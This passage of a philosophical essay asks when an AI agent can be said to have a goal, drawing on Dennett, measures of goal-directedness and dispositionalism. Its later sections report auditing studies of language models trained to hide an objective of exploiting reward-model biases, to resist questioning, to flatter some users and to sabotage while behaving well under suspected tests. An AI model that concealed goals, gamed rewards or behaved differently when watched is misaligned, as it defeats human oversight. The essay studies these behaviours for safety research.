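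A glider is a group of five cells that changes shape and, after four ticks, reappears one cell further along a diagonal. An eater is a shape that can destroy a glider and repair itself. Somebody who takes the design stance thinks in terms of gliders and eaters, and can predict a great deal without calculating individual cells, although stray debris sometimes makes the prediction wrong.

From such parts one could in principle build a universal Turing machine, a device that can run any computer program. William Poundstone, who wrote a book on the game, estimated that a self-reproducing version would take about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. The machine could play chess against itself, and an observer who knew this could predict what would appear on the screen by working out the best move for white. This prediction is risky, since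 the program may play badly or debris may break the machine, but it takes far less work than calculating the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks.

The example is useful because everything in the Life world can be inspected. An observer who talks about white's plans could check every cell if she had the time, so she is not making up for ignorance of the physics. Still, a representational realist can accept all of this. Chess programs store board positions and evaluate moves, so this one also has inner representations, made of gliders.

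Dennett therefore needs a separate argument that a pattern can be real without a matching pattern inside, and he offers another set of frames. He scattered black dots around five vertical lines, with no sharp edges. A program then repeatedly picked three dots in a column at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although nobody had specified any. Looking closely would reveal how the frames were made, but "bar code" is still a good short description of them.

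He thinks something similar can happen when selection shapes a system. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and a mind may conform to a sensible rule of thought in the same way. Training also selects for performance, so a network might reliably seek the red door without any one state that stands for it. The argument establishes only that this is possible. Researchers would have to look inside a particular network to find out whether it is like the first set of frames or the second.

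### Why the realism is mild

Dennett calls his position "mild realism" and places it among the views of four other philosophers. Fodor thinks beliefs are real only if the pattern people see in behaviour also exists, in cleaner form, in the structures of the brain. Donald Davidson, Dennett's closest ally, also ties beliefs to patterns in behaviour but is somewhat more of a realist. Richard Rorty thinks the pattern exists only in the minds of observers. Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people will stop talking about beliefs.

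Against Rorty, Dennett argues that popularity alone doesn't show that a pattern is real, because astrology is popular too. People have become rich by selling astrology but never by betting on it, whereas anyone who uses other people's beliefs and desires to bet on what they will do will do far better than chance. Against Churchland, he argues that a more detailed description isn't always a better one. A complete account of a person's neurons would predict more, but it might take so much work to use that nobody would give up the pattern of beliefs and desires for it.

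Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is only a mathematical point, but physicists take it seriously because it helps them describe real forces. He contrasts it with a point that is equally well defined but useless, his "lost sock center", which is the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost.

Dennett's realism is mild because he accepts that the same data can contain more than one real pattern, and therefore that rival interpretations may be equally good. When asked whether this makes him a realist or an instrumentalist, he replies that the view is clearer than either label.

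Some readers concluded that beliefs cannot cause anything on this view, which is close to Block's complaint about Ryle. Dennett answers with the example of a sign in a restaurant window that reads "Free Lunch". The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the best way to predict the difference is from what passers-by will come to believe, not from the colour or typeface of the letters. He says that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has thereby found a causal power. We could test this on the parcel agent by varying one thing at a time. If repainting the doors changes where it goes and repainting the corridors does not, then its aiming at the red door makes a difference to what it does. This is a respectable notion of cause, though it will not satisfy an engineer who wants to know which weights are responsible.

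### The training record in bits

The parcel agent made 1,000 deliveries, each to one of four doors. Specifying one of four doors takes 2 bits, so the bit map of the record is 2,000 bits long.

The shorter description gives one door and lists the exceptions. A simple list would identify each of the 40 misses by a 10-bit delivery number, with 2 more bits for the door, which makes 480 bits. One can do better, since the order of the list doesn't matter and only three doors are left to choose from:

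log₂(number of ways to choose 40 deliveries out of 1,000) + 40 × log₂ 3 ≈ 238 + 63 ≈ 302 bits

Stating the goal and the number of misses adds perhaps a few dozen bits. The total is still less than a fifth of the size of the bit map, so the record contains a real pattern by Dennett's test.

However, the same pattern can be described in two ways. "It goes to the red door, except as follows" and "it goes to the north door, except as follows" need the same 302-bit list of exceptions, because the red door was the north door on every delivery. The descriptions differ only in how many bits it takes to state the goal. In a language with a shorter word for red than for north, the red-door description is a bit or two shorter, but it would be strange if the agent's goal depended on that. So the compression test separates the two candidates no better than Bayes' rule did, with description length now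 playing the role of prior plausibility.

The pattern may also not be one of goal-seeking. "It ends up at the north door 96 percent of the time" compresses the record just as well without mentioning a goal. Bar code is a real pattern too, and it involves no goal. We can see what the intentional stance adds only in richer data. Suppose that each delivery takes 50 moves, each in one of four directions, so that a bit map of all the moves takes 100,000 bits. If the agent always starts from the same spot and nothing is in its way, a fixed sequence of 50 moves describes its behaviour, and attributing a goal to it adds nothing to the description.

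But suppose that the machine starts from many different places and that people keep leaving carts in the corridors. Then "It takes the shortest open route to the red door" and a floor plan might predict 90 percent of its moves. Recording the exceptions would take about 31,000 bits, over two thirds less than the bit map. A description without a goal would have to list the machine's move at each spot for each arrangement of carts, and could easily be much longer. This sort of evidence would justify an interpretationist in treating the machine as an agent. *True Believers*, in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, makes the same point about people, that the patterns in human affairs persist by "absorbing physical perturbations and variations".

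### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Dennett offers no formula for how well a goal predicts behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, supply one, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The idea is to predict the agent's choices on the assumption that it is pursuing a certain goal, and to measure how much better the predictions are than random guesses. In slightly simplified notation:

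MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

The terms are as follows.

- π is the agent's policy, meaning how likely it is to take each option in each situation.
- U is the candidate goal, written as a utility function that gives every outcome a score.
- D is one decision, and the sum adds up all the decisions the agent makes. Pa_D is the information that the decision can depend on.
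- |dom(D)| is the number of options, so 1/|dom(D)| is the chance that a random guess picks the right one.
- π* is a model of how an agent with goal U would behave. For each level of success that is possible, there is a model that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as it can be. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.)
- E_π is the average over what the agent really does, and "max" selects the model that predicts it best.

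Using a range of models makes it possible to recognise clumsy agents. If the only model were a perfect pursuer of the goal, a single mistake would refute it. The randomness keeps the observer from assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and how well it pursues that goal.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. It goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model also goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, and with natural logarithms the calculation is:

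0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50 for the model

ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for a random guess

MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chose at random would score 0.

For the parcel agent, the same calculation with base-2 logarithms gives 0.96 × log₂ 0.96 + 0.04 × log₂ (0.04/3) + 2 ≈ 1.69 bits per delivery. Over 1,000 deliveries that is about 1,694 bits, almost exactly the 1,698 bits that the short description saved before counting the bits needed to state the goal. The two methods agree because the better a model predicts the deliveries, the shorter the description it allows. Both methods also give the red door and the north door equal scores.

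Changing the conditions can distinguish between the candidate goals. In buildings where the red door is on each side equally often, the agent that steers by compass scores 1.69 bits for the north door and exactly 0 for the red door, which it reaches no more often than by chance. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure describes behaviour only in the conditions where it was measured. They suggest that true goals may be those that still predict behaviour well when conditions change, but they leave that to future work.

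MEG has some sensible properties. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and an agent always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. Easy goals also score lower. MacDermott and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulated world where the agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal to two, three and four squares, the best policy's score fell, because more policies would have succeeded anyway. Similarly, if any of three doors had been correct, the parcel agent would have scored only about 0.24 bits per delivery with its 96 percent success rate.

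More oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, the same as a mouse that always succeeds. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving worse-than-random performance a negative score. The result also depends heavily on which outcomes the observer measures. If goals can be defined over the agent's own movements, every agent that never acts at random is perfectly goal-directed towards moving just as it does. This is the same cheat as naming the frame "F", and MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by leaving the agent's movements out of the outcomes. They mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative, which would be closer to Dennett's test.

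Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from difficulties like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They replace the mouse's cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and observe that whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole depends on how one sets up the model. They also put two mice in the grid. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, calculating MEG soon becomes impractical. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

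Dennett could accept that last claim, because for him a good fit of the right kind is all there is to having a goal. Once the observer has chosen the outcomes and the conditions, anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard do establish that somebody has to make this choice, and that the agent's behaviour does not determine it.

### The interpreter and the best explanation

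If goals depend on interpretation, not just anyone's interpretation can count, because a machine would then acquire a goal whenever someone imagined it had one. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne finds in Dennett and Davidson the conjecture that our best judgements about what someone believes and desires match what she actually believes and desires. He illustrates this with an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human being who can discover exactly what a subject believes and desires.

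Appealing to an Ideal Interpreter excludes the careless visitor, but it explains the parcel agent's goal by reference to a judge who does not exist. Presumably something about the agent's behaviour would lead the Ideal Interpreter to judge that the agent wants the red door, so one might as well say what that something is and leave the interpreter out.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. One can call this version *objective interpretationism*, because it makes goals depend on the best theory of the behaviour and not on anyone's opinion. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by the combination of how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances they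 cover, and how easy they are to derive. How good an explanation must be may depend on the alternatives.

On this version, interpreters can be wrong. An ancient animist might have thought that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, but unless he could say independently when apples have this desire, his theory predicted very little. Somebody who talks to ELIZA for an hour might be sure that it has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald argue that it has no beliefs, because treating it as a lookup table explains more, including its characteristic mistakes.

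Unlike ELIZA, the parcel agent that works from a complete table makes no mistakes that give it away. An explanation that cites the table would have to include every row, while one that cites the goal takes a sentence. The explanation that cites the goal is better by all three criteria, so an objective interpretationist should accept that the table agent wants the red door. Many people will count this against the view, but a defender can say that their intuition comes from real lookup tables, which are small and soon fail.

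The criterion of ease still depends partly on the observer, since what is easy for one mind is hard for another. Dennett imagines Martians so intelligent that they predict everything people do from physics alone, which raises the question of whether people would have beliefs from the Martians' point of view. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, and Xu and Rivera (2024) summarise Dennett the same way in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. But *Grokking the Intentional Stance* also quotes Dennett's remark that human behaviour contains an objective pattern, which the Martians have missed.

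Dennett's own view seems better here, because a description saves the same number of bits for a Martian as for a human. The Martian may have no use for the shorter description, but it still exists, just as the bar code pattern exists in a frame even for creatures whose eyes cannot pick it out.

Lederman and Mahowald think that interpretationists can make a case for crediting large language models with beliefs, desires and intentions. A model can be accurately explained as predicting the next word, but it is hard to work out from this explanation how the model will answer a question about a story. It is much easier if we suppose that the model has beliefs about the characters. They grant that some of the model's behaviour, such as giving inconsistent answers, does not fit this interpretation. But people also do things that do not fit, such as shivering and making slips of the tongue, and nobody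 takes this to show that they have no beliefs.

### The thermostat objection

Thermostats are a problem for Dennett as well as for dispositionalists. We can reliably predict when a thermostat will turn off the boiler by supposing that it wants the room to be at 70 degrees and believes that the room has reached 70. Thermostats therefore seem to have beliefs and goals by Dennett's criterion, and many philosophers take this to show that the criterion is far too generous. His own examples include lightning and apple trees, which he describes as cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best path to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best, and used this idea to work out how to protect a water pump.

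According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Dennett accepts the kinship and explains why it sounds wrong. The half-dozen beliefs and desires one might attribute to a thermostat have very little to do with temperature in particular. The same device, with no internal changes, would "want" a certain water level if it were attached to a float in a water tank, and with other attachments it could control the speed of a train.

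As a thermostat gains several ways of detecting heat, then eyes, and then the ability to fetch fuel, it becomes harder to connect to a different task without reorganising it, so its states are more and more definitely about heating a room. At some point people become comfortable saying it has beliefs and goals, but Dennett insists there is "no magic moment" at which these appear.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute a stricter reply to Dennett. They use William Child's distinction between *pure* interpretationism, on which anything that can be interpreted as having beliefs has them, and *supplemented* interpretationism, on which it must also meet some further condition. For Dennett, as they read him, the condition is that the intentional stance must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermostat fails this condition because the description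 "It turns the boiler off at 70 degrees" predicts everything that its supposed desire predicts, and in fewer words.

The two replies are hard to reconcile, because the thermostat has a very simple goal on one and no goal on the other. The stricter reply also makes the choice of rival explanations matter. A physicist can explain lightning without attributing desires to it, but the electrician evidently found it useful to attribute them. Xu and Rivera describe a formal method, developed by Laurent Orseau and colleagues in 2018, that compares explanations by calculating how probable it is that a system is well described as an "agent" rather than a "device". Its developers tested it only in small grid worlds.

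Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a "unity condition" for when to prefer the intentional description: talk of goals is legitimate only if it brings together episodes that have nothing else in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A single trigger and a single movement cover all the cases, so there is no reason to say that it wants food. But an animal that stalks, digs, climbs and waits in response to quite different sights and smells does things that are alike only in that each is likely to get it food, which no list of triggers and movements would show.

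Bennett thinks Dennett often relies on something like the unity condition without making it part of his doctrine. He thinks Dennett should adopt it and drop the word "stance", which suggests that people can ascribe goals wherever they like. This is good advice because the condition gives a reason, independent of what anyone finds convenient, to deny that thermostats have goals. It still allows goals to be a matter of degree, since behaviour can be more or less varied.

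It also shows an observer what to look for in the parcel agent. If the agent merely turns left at one landmark and right at the next, it is like the sea creature, no matter how often it reaches the door. If it goes round carts, tries another staircase when the first is shut, and sets off correctly from rooms it has never started from, then those movements have their destination, the door, in common.

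## Goals that are never acted on

An agent may fail to act on a goal for two different reasons. The occasion may never come. For example, if nobody repaints the parcel agent's building, the agent never has to choose between red and north. Or the occasion may come and something may prevent the action. For example, someone may repaint the building and the agent may set off with its parcel, only to find that a locked fire door blocks the only corridor to the red door. An observer then has some evidence of the agent's goal, since the agent may wait at the fire door or try the stairs. If the occasion never comes, she has only the training record, which fits both goals.

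### The cat at the mousehole

In 1963, the philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing comes out. We would normally say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse, but its crouching is equally consistent with trying to catch a bird. Since it catches nothing, we can't use its success to tell which.

In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) uses the cat to argue against a family of theories that became popular in the 1940s, at the same time as heat-seeking missiles and other self-correcting machines. On these theories, a system is directed towards an outcome if its behaviour is plastic, meaning that it reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent, meaning that it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon hunting in a field meets both conditions,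 because it finds its way to prey from wherever it starts and changes course when the prey moves.

These are much the same features that an observer applying Bennett's unity condition would look for. Neither definition mentions goals, so the theory is not circular. But both definitions require a system to reach the outcome, or at least stay on course for it, which the cat never does. If the theorist drops this requirement, a great many outcomes fit the crouching equally well, a problem Scheffler called the difficulty of multiple goals.

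Looking at what similar cats have done at other mouseholes is reasonable for cats, but it does not help with the parcel agent, whose 960 successes were all at a door that was both red and north. Nor can the theorist appeal to what the designers intended, because an intention is itself a state with a goal, and this would explain one goal by another. Tugby also reports an old example of a weapon organised so that it kills innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. People ask about the goals of trained systems because those goals might also differ from what the designers intended.

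### What the cat would have done

The obvious repair is to ask what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. In simplified form:

The cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, adapting its behaviour as necessary.

The corresponding statement for the parcel agent is that it has the goal of reaching the red door if and only if it would take its parcel to the door's new location if someone moved the door. The two candidate goals are then distinct even if nobody ever repaints a door.

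This has the same form as the simple conditional account of dispositions, which faced a series of counterexamples in the 1990s. Tugby's main argument is that each counterexample has a counterpart for goals, and that critics of the older theories of goals had already published several of these counterparts without anyone noticing the connection.

The philosopher C. B. Martin started the series with a live wire. He imagined an "electro-fink", a machine that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live until then, but current would not flow from it into a conductor that touched it, so the conditional that seems to define a live wire is false. A fink removes a disposition when someone tests it. In Tugby's version, the cat is waiting for a mouse. Just as the mouse appears, the cat's owner offers it salmon, and it loses interest in the mouse. The parcel agent would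 have a fink if its maintenance system installed a different network whenever anyone repainted a door.

Finks generally work by changing the disposition's causal base, so in 1997 David Lewis proposed adding the condition that the object keeps this base long enough to respond. The cat would then have to catch the mouse only if it keeps the relevant psychological and physical properties until the chase is over, so the salmon would no longer be a counterexample.

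This amendment looks easier to apply to a network than to a cat, because an engineer can compare the network's weights before and after a test. But the weights may not be the whole causal base. Suppose that the agent also keeps written instructions in its memory, and that someone replaces "take it to the red door" with "take it to the north door" while the paint is drying. The goal has gone, although the weights are the same. So the agent must also keep some of its memory, but not all of it, since it has to learn where the red door now is. Anyone applying Lewis's amendment must therefore first decide which parts of the memory belong to the agent's goal and which to its beliefs.

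Masks, which Alexander Bird called antidotes, are harder to exclude. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to produce a devastating chain reaction. Reactor operators prevent this by inserting boron rods, which absorb the radiation without changing the uranium's intrinsic properties. Lewis's condition is met, but the reaction does not happen. Tugby imagines a parallel case in which a bird of prey is disorientated by strange shadows that its quarry casts, so it keeps trying to kill and failing. The locked fire door is a mask for the parcel agent.

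Adding "provided that there are no obstacles" to the conditional makes it depend on what counts as an obstacle, which is hard to say. Andrew Woodfield considered a condition of this kind in 1976. Nobody could list everything that might stop a cat from catching a mouse. If an obstacle is whatever would prevent the outcome, the conditional means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true of any cat, including one with no interest in mice.

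Mimics cause the opposite problem, because they make the conditional true when the disposition is absent. Lewis's example is a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but would break if struck, because the noise would bring a nearby "Hater of Styrofoam" to tear it apart. Similarly, suppose the parcel agent steers by compass and a porter turns it round whenever it approaches a door that isn't red. In a repainted building, it would reach the red door every time, but only because of the porter.

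Tugby also treats one of Scheffler's own examples as a mimic. A cat crouching at a mousehole would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so a conditional account seems to imply that the cat is crouching there to get cream. This example is less troubling than the porter, because the cat presumably does want cream in general, even though it isn't crouching for it. People who ask about a trained agent's goals mostly want to know about standing goals of this kind, which the agent brings to any situation, so they would consider the cat's desire for cream relevant.

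On Manley and Wasserman's formula, an object has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of cases. This handles many of these examples. If owners with salmon turn up in only a few of the possible cases, the cat still qualifies, without anyone having to list the obstacles. The formula is less useful when the interference is nearly universal. If almost every case includes the porter, the compass agent qualifies as seeking the red door. Tugby considers the proposal one of the more promising, but notes that it faces its own triviality worry.

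### Dispositions that explain the conditionals

Martin, George Molnar and Stephen Mumford drew a more radical conclusion, that dispositions, or "powers", are real and irreducible properties of things. They held that a wire's being live explains why current would ordinarily flow if a conductor touched it, rather than the reverse. On this view, such conditionals are signs of a power, and finks, masks and mimics show only that a sign can be absent when the power is present, or present when the power is absent.

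Tugby suggests that having a goal may simply be having a certain sort of power, one that belongs to a complex system and shows itself in plastic and persistent behaviour. On this view, a cat would have a power directed at catching mice even if no mouse ever appeared. This is realism about dispositions, not representational realism, since a power need not represent anything.

Philosophers who accept powers disagree about what it is for a power to be directed at something. Some compare it to the way a thought can be about something that does not exist. Others take it to be a relation between properties. Nick Kroll identifies powers with states of being directed at an end, which he does not explain in simpler terms. Tugby leaves the choice open. He also admits that it is not clear how the account can handle impossible goals, since nothing seems to have the power to do what cannot be done. Building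 a perpetual motion machine would be one such goal. And if the account requires little enough plasticity and persistence, most or even all powers will count as goals, including salt's power to dissolve.

The larger drawback is that this kind of realism does not help anyone find out which goal a system has. An engineer who accepts that the parcel agent has a power directed at one of the two doors still has to discover which door, and her best evidence is what the agent would do if the doors were apart.

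For machines, a more modest version seems to be enough. An agent's current weights, memory and body determine what it would do in any building, or at least how likely it would be to do each thing. They make the conditionals true, and an engineer can discover some of them by running a copy of the agent in a simulated building. So a dispositionalist can say that the agent in the never-repainted building already has one goal and lacks the other, if that is how it would act, and can point to the present facts about the agent that make this so. She need not decide whether directedness is a basic feature of the world, but she should give up defining the goal by a single conditional.

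### Is an unexpressed goal a pattern?

Interpretationists say that a goal is a pattern in behaviour, so they have to say which behaviour they mean.

The real-patterns view might apply only to what the agent actually does over its whole existence. On this *actual reading*, if nobody ever moves the red door from the north side, "it seeks the red door" and "it seeks the north door" describe the complete record equally well, and nothing makes one true and the other false. A goal that is never expressed in behavior is not a pattern, so the agent has no hidden preference for one over the other.

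Alternatively, the data might include what the agent would do in buildings it never enters. On this *counterfactual reading*, the two descriptions predict different behavior in the repainted building, and at most one fits well.

Dennett does not address the choice in these terms, but his remarks about dots bear on it. The program that printed the other frames also printed the one that looks like a random scatter. Dennett thinks we should take seriously the apparent self-contradiction in saying that this frame contains an "indiscernible pattern" of bars, because a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition. The frame does not contain bars just because of how it was produced. By the same reasoning, an agent's behaviour does not contain a pattern of red-door seeking just because its designers rewarded it for reaching the red door.

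This seems to favour the actual reading, but the two cases differ. The noise in that frame has wiped out the bars completely, so a bigger print from the same program would not bring them back. The parcel agent's record is 96 percent regular, but it lacks the kind of delivery that would distinguish the two goals.

The other remark fits the parcel agent better. Dennett describes a frame as a "window on an indefinitely larger world of further data". A window only ten dots wide, placed over the first bar of a perfect frame, would show only black dots. Both "all black" and "ten black, then ten white" would fit those dots equally well. Anyone who slid the window to the right would find out which was correct, but it would be strange to insist that there was no fact about this until the window moved.

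However, sliding the window uncovers dots that someone has already printed. If the building is never repainted, the dots are never printed, though they would have been if things had gone differently. The remark about windows therefore supports attributing goals that have not yet been acted on, but it does not by itself support attributing goals that never will be.

Dennett goes further elsewhere in the same paper. He likes Paul Churchland's idea that statements about beliefs are indirect measurements of something "diffused in the behavioral dispositions of the brain (and body)", and a system's dispositions include more than what it has already done. He also claims that a predictive pattern is a causal power. One tests for causal powers by varying the conditions, and what a test would show does not depend on whether anyone runs it. The counterfactual reading is the better interpretation of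 Dennett. It is also more plausible, because on the actual reading, demolishing the building on Tuesday, before the painters arrived on Wednesday, would determine whether the agent had ever had a particular goal.

If interpretationists count possible behaviour, their view loses much of what distinguishes it from dispositionalism. Both views then hold that the agent may have one goal and lack the other, for nearly the same reason.

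The two positions still differ in some ways. A pattern can survive noise, so an interpretationist does not need a clause that excludes finks and masks. She can tolerate the few bad predictions that the salmon and the fire door produce among many good ones. She can deal with the porter by asking whose behaviour the pattern belongs to. The agent and the porter together reliably get parcels to the red door, but the pattern disappears without the porter.

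She also has to choose which possible deliveries to include and how much weight to give each kind. The number of bits a description saves depends on this choice, because the deliveries the agent might make are endless. She did not face this problem when the data were a list of 1,000 deliveries. Manley and Wasserman's formula required the same choice.

### The grid without cheese

The formal measure from MacDermott and colleagues scores a goal by how much better than chance it predicts an agent's actions. Rajcic and Søgaard apply this measure to a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a grid that contains none.

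The mouse scores zero because no path leads to cheese, which makes every path equally good for a mouse that wants some. The most random behavior consistent with the goal is therefore to move completely at random, so the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese predicts no better than guessing. The score is zero however the mouse behaves, whether it is hungry and searches every corner or wanders about without any interest in food.

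Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a score of zero does not show that neither mouse wants cheese, because zero is also the highest score that any behaviour could achieve in such a grid. All behaviours score as equally directed at the cheese, so the measure cannot distinguish between them. MacDermott and colleagues interpret their measure as the evidence for goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and they warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

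A small extension of their example (not in either paper) makes the point with numbers. On each trial, the mouse goes left or right. Cheese lies on one side in a fraction p of the trials, and in the rest there is none. Whenever there is cheese, the mouse smells it and goes to it. The hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts perfectly on trials with cheese and no better than chance on the others, so with natural logarithms the score is:

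MEG = p × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × p

The mouse scores about 0.35 if there is cheese on half of the trials, about 0.007 if there is cheese on one trial in a hundred, and 0 if there is never any cheese. Yet its brain and appetite could be the same in all three cases. Someone who wants to know about the mouse, rather than how often there is cheese, should calculate the score for trials with cheese, even if nobody ever puts any in the grid.

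This does require knowing what to put there. Cheese works for the mouse, but it is much harder to know what to offer a large language model that may have a goal nobody has thought of.

### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams of people to discover it. Three teams succeeded.

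The objective had to do with reward models. A reward model is a second network that grades a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human raters, and it may have biases that no human rater shares. The hidden objective was to exploit such biases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from a freely available one, Llama 3.3 70B, in the same three stages:

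1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, for example that reward models like answers that recommend films or that state a country's population in brackets.
2. They trained it to prefer answers that exploited 46 of these biases. They held back five others by removing every example in which one of the five applied.
3. They trained it to resist questioning about its objective.

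The five held-back biases are the closest thing here to a goal that has never been acted on. The model had read about them, but its training had never rewarded it for exploiting them. When the researchers gave it 100 prompts for each bias, it exploited these biases too, and more often than before the second stage. The third stage worked so well that an automated interrogator almost never got a confession, even when the researchers had told the interrogator the secret. Some indirect methods had worked on the original model. When Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2 percent of the samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it continue a plain text about "the assistant", 11.4 percent did. Neither method worked on the rebuilt model.

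How should we describe the model before anyone discovered its objective? A dispositionalist would say that it already had the goal, since it was already disposed to exploit whatever biases it had learned about, including the five for which it had never had an occasion. Its failure to confess is no great obstacle. No single disposition is necessary for having a goal, and people with secret goals do not announce them either. In fact, one of the 52 biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws of this sort, so keeping quiet is itself a way of pursuing the objective. (It may also be no more than a separate habit, since the researchers trained it in directly.)

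An interpretationist can agree that the goal was there all along, because a pattern can exist before anyone finds it. Most of the objective was already expressed in the model's behaviour. The model kept recommending films in its answers, but the teams lacked the description that tied the films to the populations in brackets. On the actual reading, though, the behaviour up to the end of training fits "it has 46 odd habits" about as well as "it does what it thinks reward models like". The second description is not obviously shorter, since it has to include a list of what the model believes about reward models. It is better only if it also predicts the five biases that were held back. So an interpretationist who wants to credit the model with one goal before those tests needs the counterfactual reading. She also needs the tests to confirm the prediction, which they do not always do. When Sheshadri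 and colleagues trained a model only to imitate high-scoring answers, without showing it worse ones for comparison, the objective did not carry over to the held-back biases, and "odd habits" may be the better description of that model.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tested whether the third stage removed the rebuilt model's knowledge of what it was doing or only stopped it from telling. They added an "honest persona", an extra set of weights that they switched on only after the model had answered. The model admitted to none of its biased answers without the persona, but when the persona was on, it flagged 96.6 percent of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 5 percent of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama model that reviewed the same answers flagged 46.1 percent of the biased ones. Since the examples used to train the persona contained none of the invented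 biases, the knowledge was probably in the model already. But a model with extra weights is a different system, so the result does not show that the original was disposed to confess, although it is better evidence about the causal base.

Later audits show that finding a hidden behaviour depends heavily on how the model is prompted. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an AI investigator succeeded 42 percent of the time at the challenge the human teams had faced. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) then introduced 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not readily admit to. Its investigator was right in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 percent when it had a tool that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue. Some of the behaviours appear only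 under rare conditions. For example, one model gives only praise to users who work at the AI company Anthropic. The investigator seldom discovered this by chatting. When a tool made the model write users' messages, some of the invented users mentioned working at Anthropic, and with this clue the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

AuditBench also contains an example of a mimic. One tool shifted a model's internal activity in a direction that researchers associate with honesty. The altered models often confessed to bad behaviour they did not have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

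A model trained to have a hidden disposition may not have it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 AuditBench models with prompts that should have triggered their documented behaviours. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of these prompts and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. Lack of opportunity is not a good explanation for the other six, because the prompts gave them the opportunity. An auditor's failure to find a behaviour is also weak evidence that the model lacks it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that auditors who could only converse with a model succeeded much more often when it mentioned its planted bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). A model that writes about its bias less may have it just as strongly.

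A model may also not act on a goal because it suspects it is being tested. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to hide it. An auditor distinguished all three from two harmless models within two hours. During the audit, one of the saboteurs received an unauthorised request to release another AI model to the outside world. It wrote in its private reasoning that its hidden goal was sabotage, but that refusing might win it more trust if this was a test. It then wrote "Is this real or a test?" and refused, as a harmless model would have done.

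Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. A dispositionalist therefore has to ask what a model would do if it believed the situation was real, and an interpretationist has to treat an audit as a record of only part of the model's behaviour. On both views, good conduct in tests is weak evidence against a hidden goal if the model could tell it was being tested.

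## Mistakes, failures and noise

A model that hides its goal gives an observer too little behaviour to go on. The parcel agent's 40 misses are a different problem, because they seem to count against the goal. On each of those deliveries the agent had a parcel and took it to the wrong door. There are four main ways this can happen:

- Lack of ability. The agent tries for the red door but cannot do something the job requires, such as seeing colours in the dark.
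- False belief. It takes a blue door for the red one.
- Obstruction. It knows where the red door is and could walk there, but something is in the way.
- Not pursuing the goal. It is after something else, at least on that delivery.

Only the last of these counts directly against its having the goal.

Suppose the designers use the building's log to sort the misses. On 24 deliveries, something blocked the corridor to the red door, which looks like obstruction. On 10, the light was too poor to tell the doors apart. These misses are false belief if the agent took another door for the red one, and lack of ability if it could not tell and picked a door at random. The other six have no known cause and could be anything.

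### Masked or absent?

Manley and Wasserman's formula lets a dispositionalist credit the agent with the disposition without examining the misses, because 96 percent is a suitable proportion by most standards. But she still has to say whether something masked the disposition during the 40 misses or the agent lacked it at the time.

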